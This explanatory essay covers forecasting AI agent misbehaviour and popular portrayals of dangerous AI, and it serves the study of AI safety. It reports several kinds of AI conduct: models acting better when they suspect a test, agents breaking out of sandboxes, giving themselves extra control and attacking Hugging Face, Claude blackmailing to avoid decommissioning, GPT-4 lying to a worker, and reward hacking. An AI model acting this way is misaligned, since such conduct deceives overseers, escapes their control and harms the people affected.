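In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio and ignores how large the errors are. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the results on model size lean towards the opposite conclusion, since in most experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

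Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that we would still be in a much better position if a model's errors were mostly variance, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. The authors did revise their online summary, where they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and the finding about length as the most robust.

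*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what even that finding shows. A long chain of reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can, so the extra variation may come from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but it matters less to a developer who only wants a forecast, because longer runs would vary more either way.

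The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned at enormous length, and hundreds of them still worked towards the same end, which does not look much like an industrial accident. Hägele and colleagues allow for this, because they count any gap between what training rewards and what developers want as bias. They worry that this gap will account for most of the error in more capable models if developers choose the reward badly. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded some cheating in training. The study is therefore more reassuring about goals that training never rewarded than about reward hacking.

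Whether an agent looks erratic also depends on what we measure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably used the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs they gave them. Only the choice and order of tools predicted whether the agents succeeded. An observer could therefore correctly predict which tools such an agent would use, and in what order, but still get most of the inputs wrong.

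### The same model in a different setting

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's surrounding software and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's request. According to OpenAI's technical report, in preliminary experiments with Codex, the company's programming product, the rate could also fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. The Codex prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

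OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which mattered more. But the model was the same in both set-ups. A rate of misbehaviour therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, and someone who assumes the same rate in another setting can be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. For example, a model that broke out in 20% of bare research runs might do so in fewer than 0.2% of runs in the product. A tester who saw only the product would expect the model to break out in at most 2 of 1,000 research runs, when it would do so in 200.

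An average over all settings can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 990,000 agents a year in its product, where one in 10,000 breaks out, and 10,000 in research, where one in 100 does. There would be 99 breakouts in the product and 100 in research. About half the breakouts would then come from the 1% of agents used in research, and a forecast that left out research would miss them.

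### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, which they had set aside.

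When a problem's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 84% of the time. OpenAI also tests some types of banned content with deliberately difficult prompts. For those types, forecasts based on replayed conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, while forecasts based on the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

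The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been that the software they used for the replays differed from the software in the real product. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

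Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they change files and send requests to other computers. Letting an untested agent do this for real could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using records of about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, when a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original code, records of past responses and some other help, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. That is encouraging, but these were ordinary programming sessions, and the simulator would have few relevant records to draw on if an agent did something no earlier agent had done.

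### Behaviours too rare to show up in tests

Even perfectly realistic tests can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs on average. The chance of seeing no harmful behaviour in 1,000 test runs is 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90%. If people then use the agent a million times, we should expect about 100 harmful runs.

| True rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show nothing | Expected cases in a million uses |
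|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

A tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once. Williams and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale, since a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

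Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict the risk of misbehaviour across a larger number of requests. A request that a model refuses once may still have a small chance of working on another attempt, so they measured that chance for each request. The highest chance they found grew in a regular way as they tried more requests, which let them extend the trend beyond the number they had tested.

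Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10<sup>3</sup> chance. The exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The method assumes that it falls by a quarter again each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest request |
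|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | About 1 in 50 |

The method fits a straight line to log(−log *p*(*n*)) against log *n*, where *p*(*n*) is the chance for the riskiest of *n* requests. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test, so an unlucky sample can skew it.

In one set of experiments, researchers forecast how likely Claude models were to give out instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model choose an answer in which it gained power, avoided shutdown or copied itself elsewhere. The forecast probability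 was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. But developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the small test has made the bad answer the more likely one, and in those cases the average error rose to 0.14.

These were multiple-choice questions, and an agent at work may not do what it picks from a list. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in real use are the same kind as those in the test. Their method can handle more requests but not a new setting, where OpenAI found a 100-fold difference.

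Newer methods reduce the number of runs a tester needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper, describes making an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful replies more often, and then correcting for the change. As a simplified example, suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply 100 times as often as the original. If it does so 5 times in 500 attempts, dividing by 100 gives an estimate for the original of 0.05 in 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, though the original model would probably produce no harmful replies in that many attempts.

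*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies another such method to estimate how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates differed a lot between models and between collections of prompts, so a rare behaviour, like a common one, has no single rate.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a realistic test can underestimate how often an agent misbehaves if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 75% of test runs, the testers will measure a rate of 4%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real runs, the real rate will be 9.6%. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real one.

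Models can now recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues compared how GPT-5.2 behaved in standard alignment tests, which look for deception or cheating, with how it behaved in real ChatGPT conversations.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the record, classified it as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
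| The model reasoned about how someone was overseeing or grading it | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about one at the time. The replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures, which is a strong argument for using replays.

Anthropic's own reports describe the same problem. The company says that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested, which it does not always put into words, and that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of test transcripts the model's internal activity showed it was considering whether it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language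 Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

It is less clear how much this suspicion changes what models do. In the robot experiments of *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not be the cause of this difference, because an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion can also lead a model to do the harmful act. In one run, the model reasoned that the scene was a test and that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

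Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence, but their results conflict. Suppressing the suspicion raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. The distortion varies with the model and the task, so a developer cannot correct a test result by a fixed amount.

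Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the 2026 incidents in cybersecurity tests. It discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report.

### What has been easier to predict

Assuming that a new model will behave like the last one gives a surprisingly good forecast. Williams and colleagues found that, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their simulation did no better on average than assuming GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. Many of the rates had hardly changed. For the 11 that had changed more, the simulation came closer than that assumption in 8.

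Models also differ from one another by more than chance would explain. In the robot experiment, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in most runs, while three other models never fired. But these differences do not produce a single ranking from safe to dangerous. The Claude models in that experiment shot nobody, yet Claude Mythos 5 took far more unsanctioned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's hacking test. The two tests did not use exactly the same models, and their tasks had little in common. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will behave in a warehouse would do better to look at tests in warehouses than at tests in other settings.

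Some trends hold across models but are too weak to predict behaviour precisely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models exploit loopholes somewhat more often when they put more effort into reasoning, and that the size of the effect differs substantially between models. OpenAI's agents were likewise more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason more.

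The most useful regularity may be that the behaviour starts when an agent cannot complete its task. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no model had solved, and OpenAI's technical report describes similar cases from training. In May, an agent that had no internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It tried to reach the internet through the service that supplied its software. Four days later, an agent that could not reach a protein database file left a note asking other agents for it. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the computer, used this to give itself the same control, and changed the time.

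In each case, the agent had no permitted way to finish and looked for another way. Someone who knew about these cases could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would probe their surroundings and try to contact one another, though not which flaws agents would later use to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI had some of this evidence in time. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to agents using the message board during ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

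Such a prediction also suggests what to change. OpenAI now rewards models in training for pointing out that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If impossible tasks are the trigger, this training should make break-ins rarer mainly on those tasks. OpenAI could check this by running solvable and impossible tasks side by side.

Developers can also predict what an agent will soon do by reading its reasoning while it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Such warnings depend on agents continuing to write down what they intend to do. Williams and colleagues caution that future models may produce reasoning that is harder to read, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

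## How well films and well-known AI stories illustrate the concern

Many people first saw a machine hide its intentions in a film. Films and news stories about dangerous AI have reached far more people than Bostrom's papers or METR's reports, so they strongly influence what people expect a dangerous machine to look like. Some illustrate instrumental harm very well. Others add things the argument does not need, and one of the most repeated news stories describes a test that never took place.

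### Five fictional machines

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in the antenna equipment, but the two astronauts on duty can't find one. They agree in private to disconnect HAL if it turns out to be wrong, but HAL reads their lips through a window. It kills one of them outside the ship, turns off the life support of three others who are in hibernation, and refuses to let the last astronaut, Dave Bowman, back in, telling him, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

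HAL's case is nearly the same as that of Omohundro's chess robot, which stops people from unplugging it. HAL is polite throughout, and nothing in the film suggests that it hates the crew. The film never explains the false fault report, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel and the sequel *2010* (1984) do. HAL had orders to give the crew accurate information and also to hide the mission's real purpose from them, and it could not do both. On that account, the false report came from a breakdown, while the killings were a means of staying in operation and finishing the mission. HAL says it is afraid as Bowman disconnects it, but the killings would make just as much sense if it felt nothing.

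Skynet is the military computer system in the *Terminator* films. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It launches nuclear missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States. Those deaths are a means to an end, but the films never explain why Skynet wants to survive, so survival looks like its final goal. In Bostrom's argument, survival is only an instrumental goal. The danger in the films also begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, and humanoid robots do its killing, but Bostrom's argument requires neither of these.

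VIKI, in *I, Robot* (2004), is the central computer of a robot manufacturer. The company's robots must follow three laws. The first forbids them to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. VIKI observes that people keep fighting wars and poisoning their planet. It concludes that protecting humanity means taking control of it, and sends robots to enforce a curfew and attack anyone who resists. The story illustrates Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes well, because the law sounds harmless. It is less useful as a picture of today's agents, because developers do not program them with laws they must obey.

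In *Ex Machina* (2014), an inventor called Nathan keeps a robot called Ava locked in his house. He invites a programmer, Caleb, to judge whether Ava is conscious, and later admits the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. Ava makes Caleb believe it is attracted to him, so he reprograms the locks to let it out. Ava and another robot then stab Nathan, and Ava walks out, leaving Caleb trapped inside.

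None of the other four machines uses a person as a tool so directly. Nathan's death is a less clear example, since Ava has already told him that it hates him. Leaving Caleb behind may have helped Ava by stopping him from telling people what it was, or Ava may simply have had no further use for him. The plot depends on Ava's face and body, but an agent can manipulate people without either. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate programmers by writing to them under invented names.

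The best-known version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is in Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), with Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. He chops up the broom he enchanted to fetch water, and the splinters grow into more brooms that keep fetching it. The broom never foresees the axe or tries to avoid it, even though the scene looks like resistance to shutdown. The story shows that a badly stated task can be dangerous without consciousness or malice. It doesn't illustrate the other half of the concern, that a machine could work out that people are in its way.

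| Machine | Pursuing a goal? | Did it expect the act to help? | Registered as harmful or forbidden? | Told to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000 | Yes, the mission | Yes, the crew might disconnect it | Probably | No |
| Skynet | Yes, survival | Yes | Yes, it wants the missiles to kill | No |
| VIKI | Yes, protecting humanity | Yes | Yes, it accepts some deaths | No, only to prevent harm |
| Ava | Yes, escape | Yes, except perhaps leaving Caleb | Probably | No, but Nathan had set up the escape as a test |
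| The broom | Yes, fetching water | No | No | Only to fetch water |

HAL is the best illustration of instrumental harm, if viewers set aside its fear. These stories can show that such behaviour makes sense, but not how likely it is, because a scriptwriter decided how each one ends.

### Three reports that changed in the retelling

News stories seem to offer better evidence because they are supposed to be true. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone was learning to destroy anti-aircraft missiles and got points for each one. Its operator sometimes ordered it to hold fire, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used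 to give it orders.

News outlets around the world reported this as a simulated test, and some people who repeated the story left out the word "simulated". The Air Force denied running any such simulation. In early June the society added a correction to its summary of the conference, in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

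As a thought experiment, the drone story is about as good as Russell's cancer machine. The drone has a goal, the operator is an obstacle, and nobody told it to kill him. But the story depends on a strange scoring rule that gives the drone points for strikes nobody approved. If it got points only for strikes the operator approved, it couldn't earn any more after killing him. It might still gain by deceiving him into approving more strikes, so a better rule would change the problem but might not remove it.

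The story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker comes from a real test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examine whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI's system card describes how the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model said no and claimed to have a vision impairment.

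A tester steered GPT-4 towards TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, although in many retellings GPT-4 thought of hiring someone and did it alone. After a tester prompted it to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The retellings also tend to omit the main result, that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources.

Even so, nobody had told the model to lie. The lie helped with its task, and its reasoning connected the two, so the case is a small but real example of deception as a means to an end, though hardly a harmful one. The reasoning shows that the model recognised the truth as an obstacle, but not whether it recognised that lying was wrong.

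In the third story, Facebook had to shut down two chatbots in 2017 because they had invented a secret language. The original paper, *Deal or No Deal?* by Mike Lewis and colleagues, describes bots that negotiated how to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The researchers trained them on negotiations between people, then let them practise against each other for points. The points depended on the deal, not the quality of the English, so when both bots learned at once, their messages turned into strings of repeated words. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the messages readable.

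One of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, complained publicly that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. The odd language harmed nobody, and there is no sign that the bots used it to keep secrets from people. But the researchers also reported something much closer to the concern, which most retellings missed. Some bots learned to feign interest in an item worthless to them so they could later give it up as if making a concession. Bluffing earned the bots more points, though the researchers had not designed them to deceive anyone.

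In the popular versions of all three stories, the machine acts more independently than in the original. These versions leave out the details needed to answer the fourth question, whether anyone told the system to do it.

### What such stories do to people's judgement

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts and explains why fictional machines so often look like people. People think of themselves as the model of an intelligent being, fictional machines usually do human jobs, and film needs bodies on screen. Stories also need conflict, because a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull to read about. The most common image of an intelligent machine in Britain is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat.

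The Royal Society worries mainly that false fears could draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. They could also lead governments to regulate too much, or to spend time on dangers that never arise. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on discussion among experts, and the report recommends a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers. In its announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society urges more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology", which is a different aim from helping people judge the danger correctly. Some of what seemed far-fetched in 2018 has since happened, though it did not involve humanoid robots.

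Experiments suggest that an explicit warning about AI changes people's minds more than human-like wording does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read articles about AI in one of two versions. One version used phrases like "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other described the same systems as mechanisms. The wording had little or no effect on readers' views, including their views about losing control of AI. But 97 people instead read articles about catastrophic dangers, and their views changed substantially. They also began to describe AI in more human terms.

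*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied an audience at Harvard that heard a talk about AI's risk to humanity's existence, then a discussion between two sides. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates tended to change more among people who knew less beforehand. An audience whose median starts at 50% is not typical of the public, and the change is not evidence that the later estimate is better. Neither study tested films, which people watch for entertainment and may see many times over the years.

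The best argument against the films is that they teach people to look for the wrong signs. Someone waiting for a machine to become self-aware, hate people or have a metal body would have noticed nothing unusual about OpenAI's agents, which left each other notes and were trying to get a passing score. The films also make the concern easy to dismiss, because people who find Skynet ridiculous may think they have refuted Bostrom's argument, even though it involves neither self-awareness nor hatred.

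HAL, on the other hand, shows in a few minutes that a machine can resist shutdown without hating anyone. Few people will read a theorem about reward functions, but a good story can give them an accurate idea of what the theorem is about. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The exercise was a real experiment, but its design also made it a good story, which is one reason people remember the blackmail rate and forget how unusual the situation was.

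HAL and VIKI are useful introductions if someone then explains which parts to ignore. Skynet is a poor introduction because the argument does not need most of what people remember about it.

### Whether stories affect the machines

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, film summaries and articles about dangerous AI. A model might behave badly because it has learned from this text that AI behaves that way. Some people call this "hyperstition", meaning that writing about something helps make it happen.

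In May 2026, Anthropic said on X that the original source of the blackmail in its tests was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Anthropic is more cautious in its technical account, where it suggests that Claude took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations from its first stage of training about what an AI would do next. Claude "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

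The first of Anthropic's two main pieces of evidence comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model relied more on its older expectations when it played another character. But it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

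The second piece of evidence is that training on better stories improved the model's behaviour. Anthropic generated fictional stories about AI systems that act in line with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, yet training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger collection of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Anthropic is unsure whether those details matter or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

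These results are good evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay by a critic of the company, gives two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have drawn on stories about people who blackmail each other, since the affair in the emails was an obvious cue. Or its later training by reward may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many good examples could have overcome the tendency.

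A commenter replied that Anthropic's results at least make its explanation more plausible, because they show that expectations from early training survive the later stages. That seems right, but it supports only the broad claim that the behaviour came from early training, while Anthropic's statement on X was about one particular kind of text. The essay adds that such an explanation is convenient for an AI company, because readers may blame novelists and critics.

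### Experiments that change the stories

A more direct test is to train similar models on different text about AI and compare them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four fairly small models. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines, such as HAL. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

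The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. The bad action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
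|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples had only a small effect, which disappeared in situations the documents did not cover. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The good examples had a much larger effect that carried over to new situations. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but the filter removed far more than stories about evil machines, so this result does not show which texts were responsible.

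All the models then went through the same further training, similar to what developers use to make a chatbot helpful and safe. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with extra good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. In other versions of the experiment, bad examples added late in training caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

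This is the best evidence so far that writing about AI affects how AI behaves, but it has limits. The models were far less capable than today's leading ones and only chose between two written answers. They could not have carried out a plan like the one in the blackmail test. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A model can pick up bad behaviour from stories that contain no AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with users who stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories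 did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

In further experiments, the model copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. A habit of characters from elite universities appeared in 49.6% of test conversations, compared with 21.7% for a habit of characters from less prestigious universities. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people.

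If this also happens in ordinary training, removing Skynet from the data would do little, because the data would still contain stories about human blackmailers, both real and fictional. A polite, knowledgeable adviser who turns on someone, like HAL, might be a worse influence than a robot with a machine gun, like the Terminator. This is speculative. The experiment used small, artificial sets of stories, and in related tests on a model without chatbot training, the effects were substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with more ordinary text.

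### Whether this makes the behaviour less worrying

According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's explanation can be read as the simplest possible one. The test looked like a familiar story, so the model continued it, which is less mysterious than a machine that really has goals. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the blackmail came from bad examples, developers can add good ones, and results from both Anthropic and Tice and colleagues suggest that this helps. In that case, the high blackmail rates would also be weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in a situation that does not resemble a thriller.

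However, a model can continue a story and pursue a goal at the same time. In a typical example of the reasoning that came before the blackmail, from Anthropic's technical account, the model wrote that its main goal was to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", so it had to prevent this. That is Omohundro's argument almost word for word. The model may well have learned it from people who wrote about dangerous AI, but it still applied the argument to its own situation and picked a method that might prevent the shutdown.

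The explanation also covers only some of the behaviour. No familiar story seems to explain the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced partly to training that had rewarded cheating. Anthropic says it does not expect its own methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating. Lynch and colleagues also found sabotage and false labels in newer models, after Anthropic had changed its training, though in a different kind of test.

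More capable systems may not need stories to discover harmful strategies. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* compares seeking power to cheating on a programming task. A model that understands the code can see that editing the tests would make the code pass, whether or not it has read about anyone doing so. Similarly, a capable planner could do the earlier calculation about obstructing a supervisor without having heard of HAL. Stories can still change how much weight a system gives to the harm, which may be the more important part of the calculation.

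None of this is a good reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. The essay argues that a company that trains a machine on such stories is responsible for what the machine does, and that most of the writers had no idea anyone would use their work this way. It proposes removing violent AI characters from the training data but keeping explanations of why a machine might seek power, since a model could learn the same lesson from the history of conquest. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples to unfiltered text worked much better than removing discussion of AI, so developers may be able to make a model safer without removing text about people's fears of AI.
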